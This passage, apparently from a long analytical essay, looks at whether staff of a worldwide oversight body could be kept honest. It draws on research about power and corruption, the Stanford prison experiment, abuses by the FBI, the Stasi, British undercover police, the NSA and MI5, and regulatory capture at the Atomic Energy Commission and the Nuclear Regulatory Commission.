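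*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis led by Tyler Sabey of Arizona State University, combined 1,712 effect sizes from 813 samples with 269,534 participants. It supports the theory's claims about rewards more strongly than its claims about threats. Power seems to affect behaviour mainly through people's feelings, and less through what they notice or how they think. If that is right, a course that teaches officials to reason about conflicts of interest may address one of the weaker ways power affects their behaviour.

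*Why power makes people bolder*, published by the W. P. Carey School of Business at Sabey's university, reports that powerful people help others and speak up more, and are also more prone to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. An oversight body needs some of this boldness, which is not the same as corruption, because an inspector who feels powerless may keep quiet about a cracked pressure vessel. Sabey thinks power, like caffeine, strengthens whatever is already there.

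Other meta-analyses have looked at ethical behaviour more directly. Zhang and Wei (2023) pooled 132 samples and found that power is associated with more unethical behaviour, and status, roughly the respect a person gets from others, with less. A post can carry a lot of power and little status. Bostrom's freedom officers might be an example, since they could watch anybody and nobody would thank them. These are associations, though, so part of the link may reflect the kind of people who acquire power.

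*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) covers only experiments in which researchers induced a feeling of power and measured helping, giving and cooperating. Across 48 papers and 14,871 participants, there was no significant overall effect. People given an actual powerful role scored 0.10 standard deviations lower than the low-power group, and people asked to remember having power scored 0.03 lower, but neither difference is reliably distinguishable from zero. This doesn't contradict Zhang and Wei, because someone can donate as much as ever and still cheat on their expenses.

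The average may combine different effects on public and private conduct. Power made participants more generous by 0.75 standard deviations when other people could see their behaviour, and less generous by 0.37 when nobody could, though the confidence interval for the second estimate just includes zero. This would be a problem for a secret agency, because its staff would behave best in the few settings that outsiders can observe. But the contrast rests on 23 of the 106 comparisons, many of them from small groups of students. Zhu and colleagues may also have counted some data twice, because four of the ten comparisons on visible behaviour come from two works, one unpublished and one published, whose experiments match in group size and share of women. Those four include the three largest effects of the ten.

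### Does power only amplify what is there?

Sabey's caffeine comparison has some experimental support. In two experiments published in 2024, the marketing researcher Grigorios Lamprinakos and colleagues asked participants to list either favourable or unfavourable thoughts about cheating, and then to recall a time when they had held high or low power. In one experiment, online workers could then earn up to $4 by exaggerating how many problems they had solved. Feeling powerful made them cheat more if they had listed favourable thoughts and less if they had listed unfavourable ones. Lamprinakos and colleagues conclude that power gives people more confidence in whatever they already think.

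Culture may also affect whether power makes people more or less corrupt. In four studies with 447 participants in total, Cai, Guinote and Kou (2023) found that power predicted more corruption among people with an individualist outlook and less among those with a collectivist one. Their last study compared samples from Britain and China. A worldwide oversight body would employ both kinds of people, but the samples are too small to support a hiring policy.

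If power amplifies existing dispositions, some corruption in post is a delayed effect of self-selection, because the official was always inclined to abuse power but had never had any. Careful hiring would then protect a body for longer than Acton's dictum implies, provided that a test could detect the inclination in people who had never acted on it.

The Swiss honesty result counts against this hope, since the honest leaders should have resisted and apparently did not. It deserves more weight than the experiments on recalled power because its leaders controlled real money. People who have just written about a time they had power may guess what the researcher expects, a problem that Giurge and colleagues raise about much of this literature. But a questionnaire is a crude measure of character, and leaders who describe themselves as honest may never have considered what they would do with unchecked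 power over someone's pay.

### The Stanford prison experiment

In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo advertised for male students to join "a psychological study of prison life". His team picked the 24 it judged most stable and mature from the 75 who answered, and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford. Some guards became cruel, and Zimbardo ended the study after six days instead of the planned two weeks. Textbooks have long cited the study as evidence that a bad situation can make good people behave badly.

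Because chance decided who became a guard in the Stanford prison experiment, self-selection cannot explain why guards and prisoners behaved differently. But all 24 men had answered the same advertisement, so the experiment could not show how men who would never have answered it would have behaved as guards.

Carnahan and McFarland, in *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, later published as *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007), tested what kind of people answer an advertisement for a prison study. They placed Zimbardo's advertisement, with the pay raised to $70 for inflation, in student newspapers in Kentucky and Tennessee, and placed the same text without the words "of prison life" in other student newspapers. They then screened out men who reported problems such as mental illness or repeated fights and thefts, as Zimbardo's team had tried to do.

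The words "of prison life" put many people off. The plain study had 61 suitable male applicants within two weeks, while the prison study took about six weeks and advertisements in two more newspapers to reach 30. The men who applied for the prison study scored higher than the others on aggression, authoritarianism, Machiavellianism, narcissism and the wish for some groups to dominate others, and lower on empathy and altruism.

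The gaps were moderate, at most about 0.7 of a point on five-point scales, and the prison volunteers were not extreme as a group. Using the seven scores, the researchers correctly identified which advertisement a man had answered in 80% of cases, compared with 67% if they had always guessed the plain one. To check whether applicants had only presented themselves as tough enough for a prison, they asked other students to fill in the questionnaire as if applying for one study or the other. Those students' answers did not show the same differences.

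Nobody put these volunteers in a mock prison, so it remains unknown whether they would have been crueller. Carnahan and McFarland also acknowledge that men in 2004 may have volunteered for different reasons than men in 1971. Their one clue about the original group is that Zimbardo's participants averaged about 4.6 on an older authoritarianism scale, compared with 3.8 for the 2,099 people on whom its designers developed it and 4.7 for a sample of San Quentin inmates. Small differences could also grow within a group. The British Psychological Society quotes the two researchers' suggestion that similar people may have "mutually weakened each other's constraints against abuse".

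Carnahan and McFarland see the same process at Abu Ghraib, the Iraqi prison where American guards abused detainees in 2003. The company commander testified that two ringleaders had asked to work in the block where the abuse happened because they had experience in corrections, and that he agreed because he had none. He did not ask how they had used that experience, and learned afterwards that one of them had lost an earlier prison job over similar conduct. *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants* (McFarland and Carnahan, 2009), a reply to Zimbardo and his co-author Craig Haney, argues that the Stanford study neglects both of these processes as a model of how situations work.

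Archival work has since weakened the case further. For *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, Le Texier (2019) searched the experiment's archive and interviewed 15 participants, and he questioned the study's scientific merit. *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty*, by Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel, shows that the experimenters coached the guards, whereas Zimbardo's account depended on the guards working out for themselves how to behave. Before the prisoners arrived, Zimbardo told the guards they could create boredom, "a sense of fear to some degree" and a feeling of powerlessness. He spoke of "we" and "us", which put him on the guards' side. In-Mind's *Doing ill for 'the greater good'* describes an 18-minute recording from the archive in which the mock prison's warden meets a reluctant guard.

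Even with this coaching, some guards never became cruel, and a few sided with the prisoners. In a 1979 experiment that Haslam and colleagues cite, only guards given authoritarian instructions produced a regime like Stanford's. In a later prison study by Reicher and Haslam, the guards received no direction except a ban on violence, and were not inclined to be cruel. *Revisiting the Stanford Prison Experiment* (Bartels, Fischer and colleagues, 2018), a conference poster, describes two small-scale tests of the briefing itself. In them, people who heard the suggestive language gave more hostile responses than those who heard only basic information.

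The cruelty at Stanford could therefore have come from the role, from the volunteers or from the men in charge, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Haslam and colleagues favour the last, arguing that people turn cruel when leaders persuade them that harshness serves a worthy cause they share. An oversight body has such a cause from its first day, since its leaders can truthfully tell staff that they are preventing a catastrophe. An official who would never abuse the post for private gain could still be persuaded in this way.

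### Does public service keep people honest?

A job might also improve people. Many governments hope that a culture of public service discourages dishonesty even where nobody is checking. *Public sector culture does not increase honest behavior* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Tepe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,827 public employees in Germany, Israel, Sweden, Italy and Britain. The researchers asked a random half about their work in the public sector, to bring that identity to mind, and the others about where they lived and what they did for leisure. Comparing public with private workers would have mixed the effect of the culture with self-selection, which runs in opposite directions in India and Denmark.

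In the first four countries, each person then played twelve rounds of the guessing game from the Danish study, for €1 per match. Players averaged 5.97 matches, where an honest player would expect two, which implies cheating in about 40% of rounds, roughly the Copenhagen students' rate. Thinking about public service changed the number of matches by only 0.005 standard deviations, and a further test ruled out an average effect as large as about a quarter of a guess. Earlier research had found public workers more honest than private ones in Sweden and less honest in Italy, but the reminder had no detectable effect in either country.

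The British participants played in pairs. One rolled a die in private and reported the number, and then the other did the same. If the numbers matched, each player could earn that many pounds. The reminder did not significantly change how often pairs reported a match, but it made them report higher numbers, which suggests somewhat more cheating.

Yet the reminder made people describe themselves as more devoted to public service, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first four countries. Their cheating was unrelated to how devoted they said they were. An agency that judges its staff's ethics by asking about their values could therefore get reassuring answers from people who cheat.

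The study is limited because everyone in it already worked in the public sector, and answering a few questions about one's job is a weak substitute for years of doing it. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues note that schools, tax offices and police units may have quite different cultures, so the effects of some could cancel out those of others. An inspectorate with a strong professional ethic might do better than average. The researchers still advise governments not to rely on public sector culture as a safeguard, and to put more weight on monitoring, audits and recruitment on merit.

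### From a quarter of an hour to a career

The short Swiss game took about 15 minutes and paid leaders an average of $15.60. The longer one paid them $59 on average, a meaningful sum for a student but much less than a reactor operator or a foreign intelligence service could offer an inspector. Nearly all the leaders were about 21 years old and had never held a powerful post.

These games could exaggerate how much power corrupts. The experimenters offered the selfish options, no rule forbade them, and no leader could lose a job or a reputation by choosing one. An official who reads a former partner's messages usually has to break a rule and risk discovery. Older recruits with careers to protect may also be less easily corrupted than students.

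The games may also understate the problem. Fifteen decisions leave little time for habits to form or for colleagues to make an abuse look normal. The sums were small, and the leaders could do nothing to their followers except pay them less. The games' anonymity is unusual for an office but resembles conditions in a secret agency, where the people affected may never learn who made a decision about them or that anybody made one. None of the experiments shows whether the games overstate or understate the problem overall, so none can supply a yearly corruption rate for the staffing model.

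Bendahan and colleagues call for researchers to vary power in real workplaces. An agency with more qualified candidates than powerful posts could do this by assigning the posts by lottery and comparing the later conduct of the winners and losers. It would have to detect misconduct equally well in both groups, which would be difficult because the winners would have more to hide and better means of hiding it.

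## How have the staff of surveillance agencies used their powers?

The conduct of real officials provides evidence that laboratory games cannot. Surveillance agencies are the closest precedent for a body that watches everyone, because their staff can read private messages and the people being watched rarely find out. Much of what outsiders know about these agencies comes from burglaries, whistleblowers, lawsuits and the fall of governments, so the known cases are the ones that someone exposed. In each case, the agency may have hired the wrong people, the job may have changed the people who did it, or ordinary staff may have followed orders.

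### Hoover's FBI

In March 1971, anti-war activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent the files they found to newspapers. One page contained the word COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program". J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, formally ended the programme the following month. According to Wikipedia's *COINTELPRO*, lawsuits by the television journalist Carl Stern and others forced the release of more documents. In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies.

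The Church Committee's staff report *COINTELPRO* (1976) lists five groups that the FBI targeted between 1956 and 1971: the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, white hate groups, black nationalists and the "New Left". The FBI applied these labels loosely, treating Martin Luther King's non-violent Southern Christian Leadership Conference as a black nationalist "hate group". Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, asked employers to sack people, and spread false rumours that activists were informers. In 1964, FBI officials sent King a tape made with hidden microphones, together with an anonymous letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself.

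Each operation needed approval from headquarters, which accepted 2,370 of the 3,247 proposals from field offices. William Sullivan, who ran the domestic intelligence division in the 1960s, told the Church Committee that he had never heard anybody, himself included, ask whether a course of action was lawful or ethical. In *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the committee found that officials across the intelligence agencies often did not consider the law, and sometimes deliberately disregarded it because they believed it did not apply to programmes that served national security.

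Staff who disagreed with Hoover had reason to keep quiet. In August 1963, Sullivan's division reported that communists had little influence on the civil rights movement. Hoover rejected the report with scorn, and a week later Sullivan wrote that the division had been wrong and that King was the most dangerous black leader in the country. He later testified that his staff had not believed this, but would have been finished if they had resisted. Sullivan had reason to blame Hoover, who forced him out in 1971, and he pursued King too energetically for fear to have been his only motive.

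Hoover is harder to classify because his behavior changed with what his superiors wanted and how closely they checked. At 24 he ran the Justice Department's intelligence division during the mass arrests of suspected radicals in 1919 and 1920. In 1924, Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone put him in charge of the Bureau and told it to investigate crimes, not opinions, and Hoover largely complied for about a decade. Political surveillance grew again after President Roosevelt asked him in 1936 for intelligence on communists and fascists.

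By the 1960s, few officials were checking the FBI's work. J. Edgar Hoover had been director for four decades, and President Johnson had exempted him from compulsory retirement. Hoover kept most details of COINTELPRO, the bureau's covert operations against domestic political groups, from the attorneys general who were supposed to supervise him. In 1976, Congress limited later directors to a single ten-year term.

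Secrecy and long tenure also allowed agencies to target more people. The Church Committee (1976) described a consistent pattern in which programmes that began with limited goals expanded to cover lawful activity. Tom Charles Huston, a former aide to President Nixon who had drafted a plan to loosen the limits on domestic spying, told the committee he had come to see the danger that an agency could move from the young man with a bomb to the one with a picket sign, and then to the one with a bumper sticker for the opposing candidate.

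### The Stasi's loyal officers

Some of the FBI's methods were much like the Stasi's, even though the FBI recruited in a democracy and the Stasi recruited for loyalty to a ruling party. A Stasi directive of 1976 made it part of officers' job to break up opposition groups by ruining members' reputations, engineering failures in their careers and sowing distrust among friends. The Stasi called this *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition".

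The ministry roughly doubled its full-time staff between the early 1970s and 1989. Erich Mielke was its minister for its last 32 years, and his career fits Hayek's argument about who reaches the top. In 1993 a German court convicted him of murdering two Berlin police officers in 1931, when he was a young communist. Careers in the lower ranks were less dramatic, and many officers had never worked anywhere else.

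The Stasi's staff were unsuitable from the start by the standards of an employer that serves the public. But FBI staff behaved similarly despite being hired very differently, which suggests that screening was only part of the explanation. The two countries differed more in what happened next, as American newspapers, courts and senators could expose the FBI and change its rules, while the Stasi continued until East Germany collapsed.

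### Britain's undercover police

The Special Demonstration Squad, a unit that London's Metropolitan Police set up in 1968, sent officers to live for years under false names among protest groups. It also spied on the family of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager whom racists murdered in 1993. According to the Morning Star's *Police admit destroying files in Spycops inquiry*, women activists have told the Undercover Policing Inquiry that undercover officers had relationships and children with them without revealing who they were. The inquiry has also heard that police destroyed files on anti-war campaigners, unions and several individuals before the inquiry began.

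Sir John Mitting, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, published an interim report in 2023 on the squad's first fourteen years. He concluded that its results had not justified its methods, and that the squad would have been shut down quickly if the public had known about them. The Home Office funded the squad throughout those years, so officials outside the police knew it existed, but it was kept secret from the people most likely to object.

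The infiltration was official policy, but nobody has produced an order telling officers to deceive women into relationships. Only some officers formed such relationships, which suggests that character or circumstances mattered as well as the role. Living a false life for years with no colleagues nearby could also change a person. No one tested the officers before they went undercover, so the inquiry cannot easily tell whether the squad picked the wrong people or the work changed them.

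Their managers also bear some responsibility. In 2021 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about covert surveillance, found that the superiors of Mark Kennedy, an officer in a sister unit, had either known about his sexual relationship with the activist Kate Wilson, chosen not to know, or negligently missed obvious signs. Neither unit's supervisors exposed the abuses. Activists unmasked Kennedy in 2010, and Peter Francis, a former member of the Special Demonstration Squad, told journalists about the spying on the Lawrences.

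The inquiry may not finish. The Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *Spycops Survivors' Damning Report on State's Bid to Stop Inquiry* (November 2026) reported that victims had boycotted a Home Office consultation on the inquiry's future, calling the questionnaire "rigged", and had published their own consultation report. They fear that ministers want to close the inquiry early. The campaigners are a party to the dispute, but the Home Office paid for the squad, so it has an obvious conflict of interest in deciding how long the inquiry should last.

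### Searching for lovers at the NSA

After the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about the NSA's surveillance, Senator Charles Grassley asked about deliberate abuse by the agency's staff. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) replied with a list of twelve substantiated cases since the start of 2003, none of which had been ordered.

Seven of the twelve cases involved a spouse, a partner or a former girlfriend. One woman found a foreign number in her husband's phone, suspected an affair, and ended up collecting his calls. A man posted abroad targeted the phone numbers of nine foreign women over about five years and listened to their conversations. The motive was sometimes trivial. One member of the military searched a country's phone numbers to practise its language.

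| How the case came to light | Cases | Delay between misuse and discovery |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's own report, or a polygraph test | 5 | Up to seven years |
| An audit of search records | 4 | Four days in one case, within the year in the others |
| A partner's suspicion | 1 | About five years |
| Not stated | 2 | Unclear |

The misuse that went undiscovered longest was revealed only because an employee was about to take a routine polygraph test. In 2011 he admitted that he had looked up his girlfriend's number in 2004 "out of curiosity". The inspector general did not credit an audit with exposing any of the seven civilians who misused the system while working abroad. Most of those cases date from 2004 or earlier, so auditing may have improved since then. But one employee abroad searched the system for her boyfriend in 2011, and this was discovered only when she mentioned it during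 another investigation.

The penalties were mild. Seven of the twelve retired or resigned before any discipline took effect. Among the others, one civilian received a reprimand and a ten-day suspension, another only a written reprimand, and two members of the military lost rank and half their pay for two months. The inspector general recorded no prosecutions. In the staffing model, resignation removes an unsuitable official as effectively as dismissal, but someone who leaves before a formal finding may more easily get a similar job elsewhere.

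These cases offer a little evidence on whether the job changed the offenders. One man searched for a former girlfriend on his first day of access, so the job had no time to corrupt him. Two others retired soon after confessing, so they had probably worked there for many years. All twelve had access to secret systems, so they had presumably passed security vetting, which screens for spies and blackmail risks more than for jealous partners. Nothing suggests any of them joined the NSA to spy on lovers. They resemble the leaders in the Swiss experiment, many of whom broke their own stated standards once they had an opportunity and nobody was watching.

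### The FBI's searches for Americans

The FBI supplies a much larger set of records. Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies' databases therefore also contain messages that Americans send to those foreigners. FBI employees may search these databases for an American only if they are looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and use search terms no broader than necessary.

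*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's inspector general, describes how the FBI broke these rules. Department lawyers noticed a rise in improper searches from about 2016. In 2018, the secret court that supervises the programme ruled that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, violated both the law and the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. FBI staff later searched, without the required factual basis, for people arrested during the protests of 2020, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

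Software design caused much of the problem. Until 2021, FBI systems included Section 702 data in searches unless the user opted out, so some employees broke the rules without knowing they had searched that data. Witnesses told the inspector general that the designers chose this default so that staff would not miss a threat. A batch tool also let one person run thousands of searches with a single justification.

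The court also found that the FBI interpreted the legal standard in an "unreasonably lenient" way, so software was not the only cause. From 2018 the FBI needed a court order before reading the results of certain searches aimed only at finding evidence of ordinary crime. It never applied for one, although the Justice Department had reported several violations. When the department reported that the FBI had run no such searches for Americans in three months, the court replied that this "strains credulity".

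In 2021, the FBI removed the default, required a lawyer's approval for large batches, and made staff write their own justification for each search about an American. An April 2024 law required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each such search in advance, except in emergencies. The table combines the inspector general's figures with the latest count from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026).

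| Twelve months to November | FBI searches about Americans | Reviewed searches that failed the legal standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | 9.4% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 3.1% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | |
| 2024 | 5,518 | under 1% (year to April 2025) |
| 2025 | 7,413 | |

The 2021 peak exaggerates the trend, because most of that year's increase came from batch searches in a single investigation of foreign hackers. Still, searches fell by about 93% between 2020 and 2023, before the 2024 law took effect, and by more than 99% between 2020 and 2024. If the 2022 error rate applied to all of that year's searches, about 3,700 were improper. In EIN Presswire's *With the Passage of RISAA, FISA 702 Reform Has Been Delayed*, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, put the number of improper searches after the first reforms at about 4,000. These included searches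 for a US senator and for a judge who had complained to the FBI about local police.

Department lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches about Americans in the year after the 2024 law and found that 127 broke the rules. Of these, 68 failed the legal standard, 37 of them because of typing errors. Only 18 lacked enough facts to justify the search. Compliance had improved, but several officials worried that staff were now avoiding searches they should run. Some employees spoke of "FISA jail", meaning the loss of access that could follow a mistake.

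By the FBI's own assessment, very few of these staff look unsuitable. Between June 2023 and November 2024, it ruled on more than 800 matters involving improper searches. It found negligence in six and referred one employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct. The FBI may have been lenient with its own staff, but the speed of the improvement supports its assessment. Changes to a default and a form cut improper searches within months, far faster than the FBI could have replaced the people.

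### Section 702 in 2026

The good compliance figures cover only the searches that the FBI recorded as searches. One of its systems had a filter that let staff narrow results to a particular person's messages. The system did not log this as a search or require a justification or approval. Department lawyers had no access to the system but sometimes watched FBI staff use it. They learned of the filter in August 2024 and judged that most uses would probably have met the legal standard, but they had no records to check. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and restored it later that year with logging.

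On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court approved another year of collection but objected to filters that gave analysts access to Americans' messages without the required safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Eight days later the government published *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), a fact sheet that reported a 98.9% compliance rate for the FBI. The rate covers searches that the FBI itself had identified as concerning Americans and that department lawyers had reviewed.

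The government had until 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary, and by late October it had done neither. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026), a long-standing critic of the programme, accused the government of breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. Without the ruling, outsiders cannot tell how many improper searches the filters allowed, and cannot accept the 98.9% figure as a measure of everything FBI staff did.

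Searches on sensitive subjects, such as politicians, journalists and religious organisations, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, according to a report by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The board itself lacked a quorum after the White House had dismissed most of its members. A sensitive search can be proper, for example when foreign hackers target a senator. The FBI's deputy director must approve many of these searches, so it matters who holds the post. The 2024 law bars political appointees from the process. Dan Bongino, who became deputy director in March 2025, had not been a career FBI employee, but the FBI had appointed him to a career grade and so did not count him as a political appointee. He declined the inspector general's request for an interview.

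Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to extend it. Collection continues under the court's March approval, which lasts until March 2027, and the Director of National Intelligence testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced it, as Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reported. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) describes the debate over whether to put a renewal into the annual defence bill and whether to require a warrant before anyone searches the collected data for an American. Both questions were still open in mid-November.

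### How rare is abuse?

The agencies' defenders point out that few staff are caught. The NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told senators in 2013 that twelve wilful violations in ten years was "essentially, one per year". News Sniffer's *NSA employee spied on nine women without detection, internal file shows*, which quotes him, adds that managers may never have uncovered many other violations.

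A rough calculation shows how much undetected cases could matter. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people had access to the NSA's systems. Twelve cases in almost eleven years would then mean that about one person in 9,000 misused the systems each year. Audits missed six of the twelve, which came to light through confessions, polygraphs or a suspicious partner. If only one in ten of the offenders whom audits miss is exposed in these ways, there were sixty such offenders, and the total is 66. The yearly rate is then about one in 1,600, still far below the 1% in the staffing model's base case.

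So personal misuse is probably rare, even if much of it is concealed. But at these rates, a worldwide body with 45,000 monitors, the number left if software did 99.9% of the Stasi's work, would have between five and 28 new offenders a year. Each could look into the lives of far more people than an NSA analyst can.

The argument that misuse is rare also applies only to staff who break the rules. Hoover's agents and the Stasi's followed approved procedures, so an inspector general looking for wilful misuse by individuals would have cleared nearly all of them. The number of offenders is a poor guide to the number of victims, since a single batch search at the FBI covered 19,000 donors.

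Official checks catch some wrongdoing. Justice Department lawyers found most of the improper Section 702 searches through routine review, and the inspector general credited oversight with exposing the problems and forcing the reforms. The FBI relies more on staff to report their own breaches of the rules in "assessments", preliminary inquiries that can begin without specific evidence of wrongdoing. According to the GAO (2026), which audits the government for Congress, the FBI acknowledged that self-reporting probably undercounts these breaches but had not studied whether other tools could find more.

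Internal investigators may also be too ready to believe their colleagues. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, assured three courts that it had neither confirmed nor denied that a violent neo-Nazi, known as Agent X, was its informer, although a senior officer had confirmed it to a journalist in 2020. Two internal reviews blamed confusion and poor memory. After a new ten-month inquiry, Sir John Goldring, the deputy investigatory powers commissioner, found in 2026 that the officer had repeatedly lied and that his successor had misled colleagues. IBTimes UK's *Why Is MI5 Being Accused of Lying to the Courts?* reports that the team that handled Agent X had tried to correct the story, but the successor had effectively shut them down.

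The Associated Press' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026) reported that MI5 has apologised and paid compensation to the informer's former partner, whom he is accused of attacking. The High Court and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal have yet to decide whether to pursue individual officers for contempt.

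## Why have safety regulators sided with the industries they regulate?

Safety regulators typically fail through regulatory capture. The companies they oversee know the rules in detail, often understand the technology better than the regulators' staff do, and lose money whenever a regulator refuses them something. People watched by a surveillance agency, by contrast, seldom know about it and can hardly push back. Good hiring may therefore do less to prevent capture than to prevent the personal snooping found at the NSA.

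### What would prove capture?

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in his 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation". He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. Licensing rules for a trade, for example, keep newcomers out. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though it made the phrase famous.

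Stigler thought researchers should infer a regulation's purpose from its effects, by finding out who gained. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this makes capture far too easy to find. They quote the economist Roger Noll's point that every regulation moves income around, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Some of the most popular evidence for capture is also weak. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He thought the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and would come to share the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have cited the letter for decades as proof that the railways captured America's first national regulators, but it records only the prediction of a lawyer who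 worked for the railways.

Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, by the industry's own intent and action. Somebody who alleges it should do the following:

1. Give a defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one specific enough that argument or evidence could show it to be mistaken.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
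3. Show that the industry acted on purpose to bring this about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Evidence of a motive or a benefit is not enough to show capture. Carpenter and Moss accept that this standard may miss real cases, but they think people currently allege capture too often. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public is still better off than with no regulation, whereas under strong capture, Congress might as well abolish or replace the regulator. Stigler worried about rules that shut out competitors, but the usual danger in safety regulation is what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced.

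The public interest is the hardest of these elements to define. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking for it in the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works well when a statute requires a regulator to put safety first, but some statutes have also required regulators to help the industry.

### Capture without bribes

Regulators may also favour an industry because they have come to share the outlook of the people in it. The legal scholar Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, calls this cultural capture. He argues that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. In a Swiss army experiment that he cites, trainee officers trusted members of their own platoon more than those of other platoons, although the army had assigned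 the platoons at random. In another experiment, people offered more money to players who had been given a star, supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in effect at random.

None of these experiments involved regulators, but Kwak has an anecdote that does. In 2010 a team from the new American consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to somebody he took for one of the team and was told, "No, I'm one of you." The speaker worked for the institution's existing regulator. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so the two sides of the table were often the same people at different points in their careers. (Economists have since tested whether the prospect of such a move changes decisions.)

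Self-selection can also work against the industry. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the staff of the Environmental Protection Agency, many of whom presumably applied because they already cared about the environment and would think less of themselves if they gave in to polluters. Few people became bank regulators to protect borrowers.

Cultural capture is very hard to prove. Kwak acknowledged this in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), noting that regulatory decisions have many causes and that nobody collects data on which regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard to cultural capture as to any other kind, so a change in the intellectual climate counts only if firms deliberately caused it and it harmed the public. By this definition, a regulator who adopts the industry's outlook without anyone having tried to instil it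 is not captured. The public would be no safer, though, so someone designing an oversight body has reason to worry about such influences even if a careful scholar wouldn't call them capture.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed American companies to own nuclear reactors and required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. At first the AEC was more enthusiastic than the industry. Utilities doubted that reactors would be profitable, so the AEC offered them research money and free use of nuclear fuel to persuade them to build.

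The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was reluctant to publicize or act on bad news about reactor safety. In 1957 it published an estimate that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people. In the mid-1960s its researchers updated the study for larger reactors and got far higher figures, which the AEC withheld until 1973. By then it was also facing criticism over emergency cooling systems, which are supposed to flood a reactor core with water when a pipe breaks. In small-scale tests in Idaho, most of the water did not reach the simulated core. The AEC issued interim standards anyway, and at public hearings that began in 1972, scientists from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the standards. The final rules lowered the maximum permitted temperature of the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 degrees Celsius).

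Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, persistently raised concerns about reactor safety and lost his post in 1973. He later recalled that Chet Holifield, a senior member of the congressional committee that supervised the AEC, had told him that if he was concerned about the safety of reactors, it might be time for him to leave nuclear energy. Departures like this remove the people most likely to object.

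The AEC therefore had sound staff, and it depended less on the industry for knowledge than most regulators do, because the government owned the laboratories where the safety doubts arose. The main problem was its mandate, which gave officials who wanted reactors built a lawful reason to overrule those who wanted more tests. The case also fits Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture badly. The industry had little need to influence a commission that Congress had already told to help it, and by Carpenter's statutory standard the AEC was serving the public interest when it promoted reactors.

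Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in October 1974. Promotion and research went to a new energy agency, and licensing went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975 with the AEC's regulatory staff. Because the mandate changed while most of the staff stayed, the split is a rough test of which had mattered more. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, and that the NRC had sometimes favoured the industry's convenience over safety. The staff had evidently kept some of the habits they learned at the AEC.

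A generation later, when much of the staff had changed, the NRC made a similar choice. In late 2001 its staff suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it by the end of the year, but then let it run until mid-February. Workers later found that acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner the cost of closing early. The old staff and the old mandate can't explain this decision. Any regulator that can shut down a plant knows what the shutdown will cost the owner, while the accident it might prevent is hypothetical.

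### The mandate since 2024

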